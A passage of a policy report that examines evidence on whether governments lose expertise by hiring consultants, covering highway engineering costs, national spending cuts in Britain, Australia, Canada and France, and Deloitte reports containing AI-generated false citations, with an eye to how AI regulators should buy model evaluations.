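The correction matters because the researchers tested 79 survey measures, and a few of those will correlate with costs by chance. It does not solve the problem of low response rates. Only about 3% of the contractors and 13.5% of the officials they contacted replied, and in 12 states one official's answers represent the whole department. *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, a set of slides by Liscow (2026), lists "less consultant use" among the factors correlated with lower costs. The 2024 figures support only the narrower claim that costs are lower where people have fewer complaints about consultants' effect on costs.

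The staffing result comes from census data, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion. But if staffing had no effect on costs, a correlation at least this strong would still occur by chance more than one time in ten. In Liscow's slides, one more highway employee per 1,000 residents is associated with 26% lower costs. The average state has 0.92 such employees per 1,000 residents, so adding one more would more than double its highway staff. Few legislatures will pay for that, and the data offer little guidance on the effect of a smaller increase.

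### What the California engineers add

Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, followed individual engineers at California's transport department, Caltrans, which employs about 7,000 of them. They measured how good each engineer was by comparing the engineer's pay with that of colleagues who had the same job title in the same year. Caltrans has a rigid pay scale, so an engineer who earns more than those colleagues has usually moved up the scale through experience or good performance. The measure is rough, but it correlates with years of experience.

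Projects cost 11% less per mile when the engineer in charge of the whole project was one standard deviation better on this measure. Projects headed by an engineer at the 75th percentile cost 14% less than those headed by one at the 25th, a saving of $384,000 on the median project. The engineer who ran the construction phase made no measurable difference to total cost, except perhaps when paired with a strong project head. Writing the plans and putting them out to bid seems to settle most of the cost before construction starts. If the same is true of AI evaluations, a regulator with one excellent evaluator should have that person write the specification for the outside testers.

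The researchers' data and their conversations with Caltrans suggest that managers gave experienced engineers the larger jobs, rather than giving the better engineers easier projects. If so, the true benefit of a good engineer is greater than the estimate.

The same slides contain a second analysis with a stronger design. Engineers tend to retire when they reach a pension threshold, for reasons that have little to do with the state of the roads, so a district gets a wave of retirements more or less by chance. When the share of engineers retiring from a district rose by one percentage point, projects awarded that year cost 4.3% more and took 12 days longer on average. Liscow and colleagues estimate that if 1% of California's engineers retired, the state would save about $14 million in pay and benefits and spend about $80 million more on roads.

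This design has weaknesses too. Some engineers may retire to avoid a difficult upcoming project, and the effect on the median project was smaller and not statistically significant. But a study of a different part of government found similar results. According to Liscow and colleagues, Decarolis and colleagues (2020) used the deaths of officials in US federal agencies to estimate the effect of buyers' competence, and found that more competence led to fewer delays, less renegotiation and lower costs.

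The 14% in the slides is the cost difference between stronger and weaker project heads, all of them at Caltrans. None of these findings compare state engineers with consultants, although readers have taken them that way. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), for example, reported that projects managed by skilled state engineers "cost about 14% less than those run by consultants". That would be true only if consultants performed like the weaker state engineers, which the researchers did not measure.

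The California results are still the best support in this literature for the idea of the intelligent client. The public body studied buys nearly all of its construction work from private firms, and its costs depended heavily on the experience of the few employees who planned and managed those purchases. A regulator could accept that finding and continue hiring consultants for much of its technical work, as long as it kept the people who wrote the contracts.

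### Companies that hired consultants

The strongest evidence in favour of consultants comes from the private sector. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) used Belgian value-added tax records, in which companies must report their sales to each business customer. These records show nearly every payment that Belgian companies made to ten large strategy consultancies between 2002 and 2023. The researchers looked for sudden jumps in spending, defined as years when a company spent at least €50,000 on consultants and at least three times its recent average. Their main analysis covers 296 companies that had such a jump and employed at least ten people.

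To estimate what would have happened without the consultants, the study compares the clients with a "synthetic" group, a mix of companies that never hired these consultancies, weighted so that it followed the same path as the clients in the years beforehand. Over the five years from the start of the engagement, value added per worker was 3.6% higher at the client companies than in the comparison group. Wages rose by 2.7%, and workers' share of the companies' income did not fall, which counts against the view that consultants mostly help owners take money from staff. Companies that started out less productive gained more.

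The estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a gain anywhere from almost zero to 7%. The researchers also did not find a clear improvement in total factor productivity, which measures how much a company produces from all its inputs, including equipment and purchased services.

Companies choose when to hire consultants, which is a harder problem. A new chief executive might hire a consultancy and make other improvements in the same year. Because the method forces the two groups to match beforehand, the researchers cannot use the earlier years to test whether the groups were truly comparable, and they acknowledge that their estimates may partly reflect selection. They also included only companies that survived for four years after the engagement began, which leaves out any that consultants helped put out of business in that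 time.

A randomised experiment avoids the selection problem. In 2008 the Mexican state of Puebla offered local companies heavily subsidised consultants, and researchers helped it choose the recipients at random. Eighty companies worked with a consultant for a year while 282 carried on as usual. Kellogg Insight's *What a difference a year with a consultant makes* reports gains in productivity, return on assets and staff numbers among the companies offered consultants. Consultants can therefore improve an organisation, at least when it starts with weak management. The experiment does not show whether they could do the same for a ministry of experienced administrators.

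The Belgian records are also relevant to demand inflation, because they suggest that not every client becomes dependent on consultants. A year after the initial jump in spending, fewer than 40% of the client companies were still buying from these consultancies, and after two years about 20% were. Some decline was bound to follow, since the researchers had picked each company at a peak in its spending. But they also counted every run of years in which a company spent at least €50,000, and more than 70% of these runs ended within a year.

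A small number of clients, however, bought consultancy year after year. Bijnens and colleagues mention in a footnote that these were extremely large and often "quasi-public entities". Their size may explain this better than their public status, because a very large organisation nearly always has some project that could use outside help. The typical English hospital trust is also large, with hundreds of millions of pounds to manage.

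The timing of the productivity gains gives some support to the idea that consultants pass on knowledge, because the gains grew over the five years even though most clients had stopped paying consultants long before the end. Bijnens and colleagues infer that the engagements changed how the companies were organised or how their managers behaved. None of the other studies comes closer to showing that clients retain something after the consultants leave, but what they retain need not be expertise. A company can merge two departments on a consultant's advice and produce more with fewer people without its managers getting any better at identifying such changes themselves.

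### How much carries over to a regulator

The Belgian study is the most favourable to consultants and probably the least relevant to government. It excludes public bodies. It also excludes the Big Four, because the researchers could not separate their strategy work from their auditing and tax advice, so it provides little evidence about some of government's main suppliers. The hospital study does cover public bodies, but they were buying management advice, and hospitals are not regulators. The highway research is the closest match, since the departments buy technical services and have to judge them. But highway officials can compare the price of a mile of asphalt with what neighbouring departments pay, while an AI regulator has few peers to compare itself with. If an evaluator misses a dangerous ability in a model, nobody may find out for years.

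A better study would compare public bodies that hired consultants with others that wanted to but couldn't, for reasons unrelated to their own competence. Bijnens and colleagues point to clients refused because of conflicts of interest as a possible comparison group. Half of the consultants they surveyed named such conflicts as a common reason for turning clients away, but the researchers could not find systematic records of these refusals among companies. Governments keep records of their tenders, so a future study might more easily identify regulators whose chosen supplier had to withdraw.

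Such a study would also have to measure what an organisation's staff know and whether they could do the consultants' work themselves. The existing studies measure hospital costs, road costs and company output instead. For a regulator, those measures could be misleading. An AI office that accepted every safety report after a quick read would have low costs and high output per employee, so it would look very efficient by these measures.

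## How reliant did governments become, and what happened when they cut back?

Britain, Australia, Canada and France have promised in recent years to spend less on outside firms. After a cut, officials have to do the work themselves, buy it under another label or leave it undone. These governments mostly measured money, and sometimes staff numbers, rather than skills, so it is hard to tell from the results whether consultants had been keeping officials from learning. Each country also defines consultancy differently, so the national totals can't be reliably compared.

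### Four figures for British spending

The Treasury estimates that central government spent £1.36 billion on consultants in 2022-23. Officials also use three other sources, and the National Audit Office compared all four. Its figures are in billions of pounds and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Source | 2017-18 | 2021-22 | 2022-23 | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments' annual reports | 0.94 | 1.50 | 1.34 | +43% |
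| Departments' returns to the Treasury | 1.33 | 1.57 | 1.36 | +2% |
| Oxygen Finance (sorts published invoices) | 1.49 | 2.26 | 1.68 | +13% |
| Jaggaer (sorts internal purchasing records) | 1.40 | 2.61 | 2.23 | +59% |

The sources differ on the trend as well as the amount. After inflation, the Treasury returns show a fall over the five years, while Jaggaer shows a large rise. In 2023 Rachel Reeves, who became chancellor the following year, said consultancy spending had "almost quadrupled in just six years", as Ward-Brennan reports in *Why Labour can't kick Whitehall’s consultancy habit* (2026). None of the four sources shows spending even doubling between 2017-18 and its peak, though she may have used other data or an earlier starting year.

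The government judges its progress by the annual reports. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told MPs that she trusted these reports because the National Audit Office checks them. A director of the National Audit Office then pointed out that the consultancy figure appears at the front of each report, where auditors provide less assurance than they do for the accounts at the back. In its own study, the office calls the figure "unaudited".

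The National Audit Office found that departments often do not know what their own staff can do, so they may hire a firm for work those staff could have done. It had already called departments' workforce planning "under-developed" in 2016.

Consultancy spending rose during much of the period in which the civil service grew, so a shrinking workforce does not explain the increase. One MP at the hearing put the civil service at about 551,000 people, 35% more than in 2016. Brexit and the pandemic created work for both officials and consultants. The pattern was similar in English hospitals, where trusts with more managers also hired more management consultants.

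### Why Britain closed its in-house consultancy

From 2010, the Cabinet Office had to approve consultancy purchases worth at least £20,000 or lasting at least nine months. It withdrew this rule in 2023 to save administrative work, and its remaining checks apply only to contracts above £20 million. The old rule may not have had much effect. Little told MPs that requests used to arrive so late that officials had to approve nearly all of them. All four sources show spending rising between 2017-18 and 2022-23, and the rule was in force for almost all of that time.

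The Cabinet Office also closed the Government Consulting Hub in January 2023. It had opened the hub in May 2021 to cut spending on consultants and teach civil servants to do "consultancy-type work" themselves. According to the National Audit Office, the hub had 70 to 100 staff, although Little remembered about 40. Its staff advised departments, which covered their costs, and checked departments' planned purchases for work that someone in government could already do.

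Accounts of why the hub closed differ. Little told MPs that ministers at the time wanted a smaller civil service, so they cut the hub's staff. An official answer published by Parallel Parliament presented the closure as a sign of progress, since other parts of government could now take over the hub's work. A trade article, *Government ditches plan to reduce ‘consulting dependency’*, relayed a *Financial Times* report in which insiders admitted that the scheme "didn't work" and that departments still preferred outside firms.

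Little estimated that the hub saved around £4 million compared with hiring consultants. That is about 0.3% of one year's consultancy spending, so the hub was too small to change the national total much, even if it did good work. It also had little time to build a reputation with departments that already knew the firms.

If Little's account is right, the closure shows a weakness of headcount targets. They include advisers on the public payroll but not advisers from firms, so a department can meet its target by paying a firm more for the same work. Little said that permanent staff with the right skills are much cheaper than consultants.

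Consultancy spending nevertheless fell in each of the next two years. The end of the pandemic probably had a much larger effect than the closure of the hub or the removal of the spending rule, so the totals cannot show how either decision affected spending.

### The pledge to halve spending

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to stop all non-essential spending on consultants and then halve the total. It told departments to get their most senior official's approval for contracts worth £100,000 or lasting three months, and a minister's approval for those worth £600,000 or lasting nine months.

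The government says it beat its first target. Trendall (2026), in *Consultancy spend*, reports that departments spent £910.6 million between July 2024 and March 2025, which officials counted as a reduction of £602.7 million because departments had planned to spend more. The plans came to just over £1.5 billion for nine months, or about £2 billion a year, but the highest full-year total in the annual reports that the National Audit Office examined was £1.5 billion. Much of the reported saving may therefore be money that departments would never have spent.

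The year-on-year fall was smaller. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) found that consultancy spending dropped by £179 million, or 14%, between 2023/24 and 2024/25, to £1.1 billion at 2025/26 prices. Spending had been falling since 2021/22, when it peaked at £1.7 billion.

The pledge may not have caused even the 14% fall. The Home Office accounted for £136 million of it, and the Institute for Government suggests that the department spent less because the new government changed migration policy, including by dropping the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The environment department spent less largely because a flood-defence programme moved on to construction. Both departments needed less advice, so their lower spending doesn't show that they had learned to manage without consultants.

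Consultancy spending fell in every department except three fairly new ones, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. Trendall puts that department's spending at £54 million. Trendall gives the departmental figures as nine-month totals, but they add up to more than £1 billion, which is too much for nine months. They may cover the full year, since the energy department's £160.9 million closely matches the annual figure its commercial director gave MPs.

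### Relabelling and skills in Britain

Several departments changed how they classified their spending while the pledge was in force. The Department for Work and Pensions moved much of the consultancy spending it had reported for 2023/24 into the professional services category. The tax authority said some of its reported consultancy spending belonged under contracted-out services. A Treasury official told MPs that the Ministry of Defence had recorded one large contract mainly as consultancy when it was mostly professional services.

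These may well be honest corrections. The Institute for Government thinks the new attention to consultancy led departments to examine their records more closely. But the corrections still bring the government closer to its target without changing what the state buys.

Some evidence suggests that departments did not relabel consultancy spending on a large scale. If they had replaced consultants with agency workers, spending on temporary staff should have risen, but it fell from £8.8 billion in 2021/22 to £5.9 billion in 2024/25. Most of that fall was in health, where the NHS has been cutting its use of agency staff, so smaller departments could still have made the switch. The Treasury also expects combined spending on consultancy, professional services and temporary staff to fall by £1.17 billion in real terms by 2030, though this forecast comes from the departments' own plans.

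Relabelled work would be easiest to record as professional services. Departments' annual reports give figures for consultancy and temporary staff, but MPs had to ask separately for three years of figures on professional services spending. The government provided them in the Cabinet Office's *Annex 1 to the letter from the Government Chief Commercial Officer* (2026).

Officials seem to have taken over some work from consultants and temporary staff. The health department's consultancy spending fell by £494 million between 2021/22 and 2024/25. The department attributes much of the fall to moving the Test and Trace programme into a public agency, and the Institute for Government assumes that the agency's staff took over work from consultants. The Ministry of Defence has reported that some programmes that had relied on temporary staff were moving to a more permanent workforce. Neither example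 shows how well the new staff do the work.

Little told MPs that departments' draft workforce plans showed them hiring more digital specialists and project managers while spending less on consultants. The plan for the whole civil service has taken longer. In 2026 HM Treasury told MPs that officials were reworking it alongside a plan for technology and AI. That July, Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office and HM Treasury urged to 'up their game'* (2026) reported that the National Audit Office wanted better workforce planning from the Cabinet Office and HM Treasury.

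The government has a separate policy on insourcing, or moving work from outside firms back to public employees. The Cabinet Office's *Ambition to end era of ‘outsourcing by default’* (2026) announced guidance for bringing services back in-house, and its leading examples were cleaners and security staff. Insourcing could improve those workers' jobs, but it would do little to help a department that cannot assess an AI model.

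The government also wants to cut the civil service's administrative costs by 16% by 2030. The Institute for Government warns that departments can meet both goals only if they identify the skills they now buy from consultants and start training their own staff in them. If a department cuts its specialists and consultants at the same time, it may end up doing less work.

### Why Big Four contracts grew at the same time

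Other figures suggest the pledge is failing. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Big Four scoop £1.5bn in government contracts*, reports data from Tussell, a company that tracks public contracts. By mid-October 2026 the Big Four had won more than £1.5 billion in contracts for the year, compared with £1.04 billion in all of 2025. Their only better year in records going back to 2012 was 2020, at the height of the pandemic.

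Tussell counts a contract's full value in the year the government signs it, so its totals for awards can differ widely from what departments spend on consultancy that year. In the largest award of 2026, KPMG and EY won a £456 million contract to train civil servants over two years. All of it counts towards awards in 2026, although the cost would average £228 million a year if departments use the contract in full. Little or none of it may appear as consultancy in the accounts, because training is mostly a different kind of service.

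The two measures also differ in the work they include. The Big Four figure covers everything those firms sell to the public sector, including IT. Ward-Brennan reports a separate Tussell estimate of £3.7 billion for public sector management consultancy in 2024/25. A Treasury official told MPs that Tussell relies on the industry codes that companies choose when they register. If a company registers as a management consultant, its software projects may be counted as consultancy too.

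Spending can also stay high after awards fall, because departments have to honour contracts already signed. In late 2024 Tussell calculated that more than £3.4 billion of consulting contracts would end between then and early 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Consultancy spending yet to drop to pre-pandemic levels*. Likewise, the contracts signed in 2026 could raise spending in 2027 and 2028.

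Excluding the training contract, the Big Four's awards for 2026 come to about £1.08 billion, slightly more than they won in all of 2025, with eleven weeks of the year still to go. Awards therefore probably grew even without this deal, but by much less than the headline figures imply. The government's claim that consultancy spending has fallen could still be true, even though awards rose.

The contracts show that the state still depends on the same firms for a lot of skilled work. Deloitte won £650 million of contracts, including one worth £200 million for the Home Office's data and analytics unit. This kind of technical work is closer to AI evaluation than most management advice is. The training contract is harder to judge. It could make thousands of officials better at their jobs, but the government will have to buy training again in two years if nobody in the civil service has learned to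 design and teach the courses.

### Australia counted the workers

Australia has better evidence than Britain that jobs came back in-house, because it counted workers as well as spending. Its first Audit of Employment covered 112 government agencies in 2021–22. They used the equivalent of 53,911 full-time external workers, costing A$20.8 billion, and directly employed 144,271 people, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Rebalancing the APS workforce*. External workers made up about 27% of the combined workforce.

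The Department of Finance's *Report on the 2023-24 Audit of Employment* (2025) blames the previous government, which it says used a "shadow workforce" to keep an artificial cap on the size of the public service. A government has an interest in criticising its predecessor, but the explanation is plausible, because managers who need more people will hire them through contracts if a cap limits only the payroll. This is the strongest sign from any of these countries that outsiders were replacing permanent staff.

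Australia introduced its Strategic Commissioning Framework in 2023, the year the public learned that a PwC partner had shared confidential government tax plans. The framework reserves "core work" for public servants and gives examples of such work. According to the National Audit Office, an agency that uses consultants for core work must plan its workforce carefully and build its own staff's knowledge. An AI regulator could use such a rule to reserve the review of safety reports for its own staff.

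The second audit found 21,970 full-time external workers in 2023-24, at a cost of A$6.0 billion. That is less than half the total for two years earlier, but the Department of Finance says the audits are not directly comparable and treats the second as a new starting point. The first audit included outsourced services such as cleaning, security and facilities management, which the second left out. Some agencies also gave incomplete figures in the first audit, so it may have undercounted consultants, contractors and agency workers.

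The second audit also shows that consultants were a small part of the external workforce.

| Type of external worker | Cost (A$ million) | Full-time workers | Cost per full-time worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors (specialists under the agency's direction) | 3,961 | 12,700 | A$312,000 |
| Labour hire (general staff supplied by an agency) | 1,475 | 7,840 | A$188,000 |
| Consultants (independent advice) | 536 | 1,430 | A$375,000 |

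Contractors and labour hire workers, both classed as contingent labour, accounted for 91% of the spending, so a campaign aimed only at consultants would have left nearly all of it untouched. IT and digital work was the largest field, at 30% of the total. Data and research, the field closest to AI evaluation, cost A$357 million, and most of its external workers were contractors or labour hire. Officials supervise contractors, so they have more chance to learn from them than from a firm that delivers a finished report.

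The Australian government reports 11,800 "conversions" of external labour during its first term, which ended in 2025. That is more than half of the external workforce that the second audit found. The National Audit Office, citing Australia's public service, reports that the service had 18,747 more permanent staff and 2,285 fewer temporary staff in 2024 than in 2023. Permanent staff numbers rose by much more than temporary staff numbers fell, so the government was expanding the public service as well as replacing outsiders.

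Converting a contractor's role into a public service job may help government build skills, especially if the contractor takes the job and stays. But the totals do not show how often that happened, or whether the converted roles were for data scientists or call-centre workers. The audits also cannot show whether the new rules worked, because the rules apply to core work, while the Department of Finance notes that the second audit covers all work.

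The government also claims savings of A$5.3 billion during its first term, but this figure combines external labour with other non-wage expenses, so nobody can tell from it how much less the government spent on consultants. It has promised another A$6.4 billion in savings on the same combined basis and says it expects the public service to reduce its use of external labour further.

### Canada's much larger total

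Canada's federal government spent almost C$19.2 billion on professional and special services in 2025-26 (Morrison, 2026, *Federal government spent $19 billion on external consultants last year*). It had promised to cut back on contractors, but spending fell by only about 1.5% from C$19.5 billion the year before.

This total covers much more than consultancy, although the headline describes it all as spending on consultants. The suppliers included Bell Canada, Microsoft and the City of Toronto as well as KPMG. The total is useful for tracking Canada's use of outside suppliers in general, but it cannot show whether departments bought less advice, because a rise in software or telecoms spending could easily hide a fall in consultancy spending.

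In *The Permanence of Temporary Services* (2014), the political scientists Michael Howlett and Andrea Migone argued that federal departments had come to rely on consultants as a lasting part of how they worked. Most Belgian companies, by contrast, stopped buying consulting services within two years.

In 2024, Canada's Auditor General reported on 97 federal contracts awarded to McKinsey between 2011 and 2023. About 70% were awarded without competition, and departments often could not show that they had received value for money. These findings are evidence of poor buying and suggest that some departments were not intelligent clients, but they do not establish that McKinsey caused the problem.

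In its November 2025 budget, Canada's federal government planned to shrink the public service to about 330,000 people by 2028-29, roughly 40,000 below its peak, and to spend less on consultants. Australia added permanent staff while it cut external labour, but Canada is trying to reduce both, so its departments will have fewer people to take over the work they stop outsourcing. If spending on outside services stays near C$19 billion while staff leave, Canada will depend more on its suppliers without spending more on them.

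### France, Germany and the in-house alternative

A French Senate inquiry brought ministries' use of consultancies to national attention in March 2022. It found that they had spent about €894 million on consultancy in 2021, up from about €379 million in 2018. France then tightened its rules for buying consultancy and expanded its own advisory service. The National Audit Office reports that a purchasing unit and this service helped cut the state's consultancy spending by €191 million between 2021 and 2023. That is about a fifth of the Senate's figure for 2021, if both figures cover the same spending.

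The in-house service probably explains only part of the cut. It took its current form in 2024, after the period in question. A predecessor had existed since 2007, but even now the service has only 55 specialists. Stricter purchasing could have achieved most of the cut even if ministry staff learned no new skills. As in Britain, the reported result is a sum of money, which doesn't show whether ministries gained expertise.

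Germany has gone much further with in-house advice. Its state-owned consultancy, PD, has advised public bodies since 2008 and employs more than 900 people. The National Audit Office's comparison of the four countries shows that this is unusual.

| Country | In-house consultancy | Opened | Staff | Still open in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Government Consulting Hub | 2021 | 70–100 | No, closed in January 2023 |
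| Australia | Australian Government Consulting | 2023 | 32 (40 planned) | Yes |
| France | Agence de Conseil Interne de l'État | 2024 (predecessor 2007) | 55 | Yes |
| Germany | PD | 2008 | More than 900 | Yes |

An in-house consultancy's size limits how much outside work it can replace. Australian Government Consulting reported 32 staff, while agencies used the equivalent of 1,430 full-time consultants in 2023-24. Even if each of the 32 replaced a consultant, they would cover about 2% of the work. PD is large enough to take on major projects in construction, infrastructure, finance and digital services. Its legal form may also have protected it. Because PD is a company, its employees probably do not count towards the size of a ministry, whereas the British hub's staff were civil servants and easy to cut.

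An in-house consultancy keeps knowledge within the state when a project ends, and the same team can use that knowledge for its next client. But officials who hand their work to PD lose practice just as they would with Deloitte. Fees can also create some of the same incentives that private firms have. Australian Government Consulting aims to support itself by charging departments, so it will need repeat business, although it has no shareholders who want it to grow.

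The model could suit AI regulation because several public bodies may need the same rare specialists. An AI regulator might need a virologist for only three weeks a year, but a team that also served the health ministry and the security services could employ one full time. Each body would still need to know enough to commission the team's work and judge it. The team would also have to compete with frontier labs for staff, which is harder than recruiting experts in school buildings, as PD does.

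## Does hired advice improve policy?

Advice improves policy if it is accurate and leads officials to act better than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so most of the evidence covers only accuracy or client satisfaction. Even the data-rich hospital studies could not establish whether consultants made services worse. Individual cases can add evidence where outsiders were able to check the work, as they were with three recent Deloitte reports and, to a lesser degree, two projects that have won praise.

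### Two reports with invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the government can stop payments to welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. A letter from the Department of Finance describes an independent assurance review with an in-depth look at the system's code. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* says the review focused on whether anyone could trace the software's rules back to the law. This mattered because the Commonwealth Ombudsman separately found that agencies had acted unlawfully when they cancelled payments under the framework.

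According to the Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025), Deloitte's A$440,000 report for the Australian government cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, spotted the problem and alerted the media. When a journalist took an academic's concerns to the department, its deputy secretary called the allegations serious and asked Deloitte for an answer the same day.

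Officials had come close to noticing the false references earlier. DEWR has released an email of 1 July 2025, three days before the final report was due, in which an official told Deloitte about broken links in two footnotes and listed them as "formatting issues". The timetable gave the department until the end of the next day to send its comments. An invented source will often have a dead link, and a quick search for the titles would have shown whether these sources existed. Links also break for innocent reasons, however, and the email does not establish that these two footnotes were among the false ones.

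Deloitte refunded A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The department posted a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department had to replace that version in February 2026 to make further corrections.

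Deloitte maintained that the first round of corrections did not affect its findings. That is plausible for findings from inspecting the code, but less reassuring for the legal parts of a report about whether a system follows the law.

Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for a plan to relieve its shortage of nurses and doctors. The Independent, a local news outlet, revealed in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan cited at least four papers that do not seem to exist. Two of them supported claims about saving money, one through incentives to keep staff and the other through local recruitment. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor whom the plan named as an author of the incentives paper, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

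By then the plan had been public for six months, and the province had also chosen Deloitte to review its nursing workforce. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that the province paid for the plan in eight instalments, so officials probably had some chance to withhold money until they had checked the work.

Deloitte Canada promised to correct the citations. The firm said it had used AI to support a small number of citations but not to write the plan, and that it stood by its recommendations (The Independent, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). Neither the firm nor the government answered the outlet's questions about a refund. The health department asked Deloitte to review its own report. The department later argued that the plan's lasting value is its model for forecasting staff needs, which the false citations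 did not affect. That may be true, but the department had missed the false citations, and a forecasting model is much harder to check.

In *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*, Brake (2026) reports that the province revised its contract templates ten days after the story appeared and added further safeguards in January 2026. Suppliers must now declare every intended use of AI, and the government may refuse or audit that use. These rules should make it easier to know when a firm has used AI, but someone still needs to check the references in the firm's work.

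### The watchdog and the emails

A resident, Chris Bruce, complained about the health plan to Chartered Professional Accountants of Newfoundland and Labrador, which disciplines the province's accountants. The regulator decided to investigate, but told him in a letter of 28 May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. According to Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*, this was because the province had signed its contract with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not registered with the regulator. Neither Deloitte LLP, the registered accounting firm, nor any of the regulator's members had any part in the report.

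Bruce complains that the report carries only the shared "Deloitte" brand until the last page, where a mark appears. A government that hires the consulting arm of a Big Four firm may therefore get the familiar name without the professional discipline that applies to the firm's audits. If so, its own officials are the main check on quality.

Those officials also involved the supplier in their discussions about how to answer the press. According to emails Brake describes, on 20 November 2025 a communications official circulated a draft reply to The Independent, noting that the health minister, her deputy minister and "Deloitte" had approved it. Less than an hour later, the official wrote that Deloitte had requested a small edit. The minister was not comfortable with the resulting statement and drafted her own, which the government sent instead, so Deloitte's wording may not have survived.

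The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's review. Outsiders can't check that claim because the government blacked out the requested edit before releasing the emails. Asking a supplier about dates is normal, but asking it to approve a statement about its own errors is harder to defend, since the government was supposed to be judging how serious those errors were.

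### A staffing report that miscounted the staff

Wellington City Council in New Zealand paid Deloitte NZ$435,000 for a report on its processes and spending. The report, released in November 2025, estimated that the council had 330 surplus staff (RNZ, *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff*, 2025). According to Wong (2026), in *Mayor*, Deloitte had double-counted some staff and used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a pressure group. A council paper of August 2026 listed more mistakes: Deloitte had costed part-time workers at full-time salaries, assumed that jobs with "project" in the title were duplicates, and overstated staffing costs by NZ$21.5 million. The paper gave 284 as a more accurate figure, with the caveat that it did not allow for other assumptions that might also be wrong.

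The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but he did not say which. Deloitte, when asked about the report, said it uses AI tools where appropriate, has a human sign off its findings, and stands by the conclusions. Little's claim remains unproven. Whether it is true hardly affects the quality of the advice, because an analyst could easily make all of these mistakes without AI.

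The council did examine Deloitte's report. On the day of its release, the council's chief executive said the council's job was now to test Deloitte's views, but its paper came nine months later. The PSA (2025), a union with an obvious interest in protecting jobs, had called the report fundamentally flawed on the day of release and pointed to fine print saying its assumptions needed validating. Wong does not mention a refund. Little, however, found some of the advice useful, particularly the finding that the council managed its contracts very badly.

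### Careless suppliers and inattentive clients

| Report | Main error | A check that could have caught it | Who exposed it | Time from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Invented papers and court quotation | Looking up the references | An academic | Under three months |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Invented papers | Looking up the references | Journalists | Six months |
| Wellington | Miscounted staff | Comparing the figures with the council's payroll | The council, for many of the errors | Nine months |

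A careful firm would have caught the false references in Deloitte's Australian and Newfoundland reports. The clients missed them too, but looking up a reference takes patience and very little expertise, so even a department full of excellent specialists could have done the same. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of outsourcing, sees the reports as products of a "consulting trap", in which governments have lost the expertise to make policy without firms. The cases support only the narrower conclusion that officials accepted the reports without checking them properly. They may have lacked the skill or the time, or simply trusted the firm's reputation.

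Governments can make the same mistake without a consultancy. In 2025 reporters found AI-generated errors in Newfoundland's Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools. Its two authors said the errors had probably arisen inside government after they submitted their draft, and Brake reports that the education department appeared to confirm this. Writing the health plan in-house would not have helped if nobody there had checked it either.

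We also cannot infer from three bad reports how often hired advice is bad. Journalists write about reports with invented sources and ignore the many competent ones, while errors in other reports may have gone unnoticed. A government could find out by checking every reference in a random sample of the reports it has bought. AI models can now do much of the checking, leaving officials to examine the doubtful cases.

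An AI regulator should probably worry more about errors like those in Wellington. A false assumption in a calculation leaves no dead link, and the council could find the errors only because it knew its own workforce. A regulator that hires a firm to test a lab's model has no comparable records of its own. It would need the firm's raw results, a description of each test, and staff who could use them to work out how the firm reached its conclusion.

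### Queensland's attempt to buy skills along with advice

The Queensland Treasury Corporation, the Australian state's central financing authority, wanted government staff to learn skills from consultants. After a restructuring in 2015, it set up a network of elite strategy firms, matched them to projects in health, justice and social housing, and included specific targets for passing on skills in its contracts. The corporation's own staff were to learn more about policy, while departmental staff were to learn data analysis, contract management and commercial skills. The firms worked in short, intense "sprints", so officials had to gather the data beforehand and stay involved throughout.

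ANZSOG's *Rethinking the commissioning of consultants to enhance government policy capacity* (2021) summarizes a study of the arrangement by Catherine Althaus, Lisa Carson and Ken Smith, who worked at ANZSOG. They found that officials' analytical skills improved strongly through watching the consultants and doing some of the work, and they also reported savings. This is the best evidence among these cases that officials can learn from a contract, but the study was qualitative, had no comparison group, and did not test whether the officials could later run a similar project alone.

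The conditions were also unusually good. Three former Australian officials, writing in The Canberra Times, say that the corporation "knew exactly what it needed", so it was already an intelligent client. Elite strategy firms usually cost about twice as much as the Big Four, which is more than most public bodies can afford, but the corporation's financing model made them affordable. An agency short of both money and skills could copy the contract clauses but would still lack those advantages.

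Better skills do not guarantee better policy either. ANZSOG notes that it was not always clear who had the authority to take a project's recommendations to political leaders, and that much of the value depended on whether agencies carried them out.

The former officials also describe a review with a more visible result. In 2020 Australia's governments hired the consultancy Nous Group to review their partnership on early childhood education, which the federal government had been funding one year at a time. The 2021 federal budget then committed more than A$400 million a year over the long term. The article also credits "other lobbying", so the review may have played only a small part. Stable funding was a change in policy, but it is not evidence that children learned more.

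### What satisfied clients can tell us

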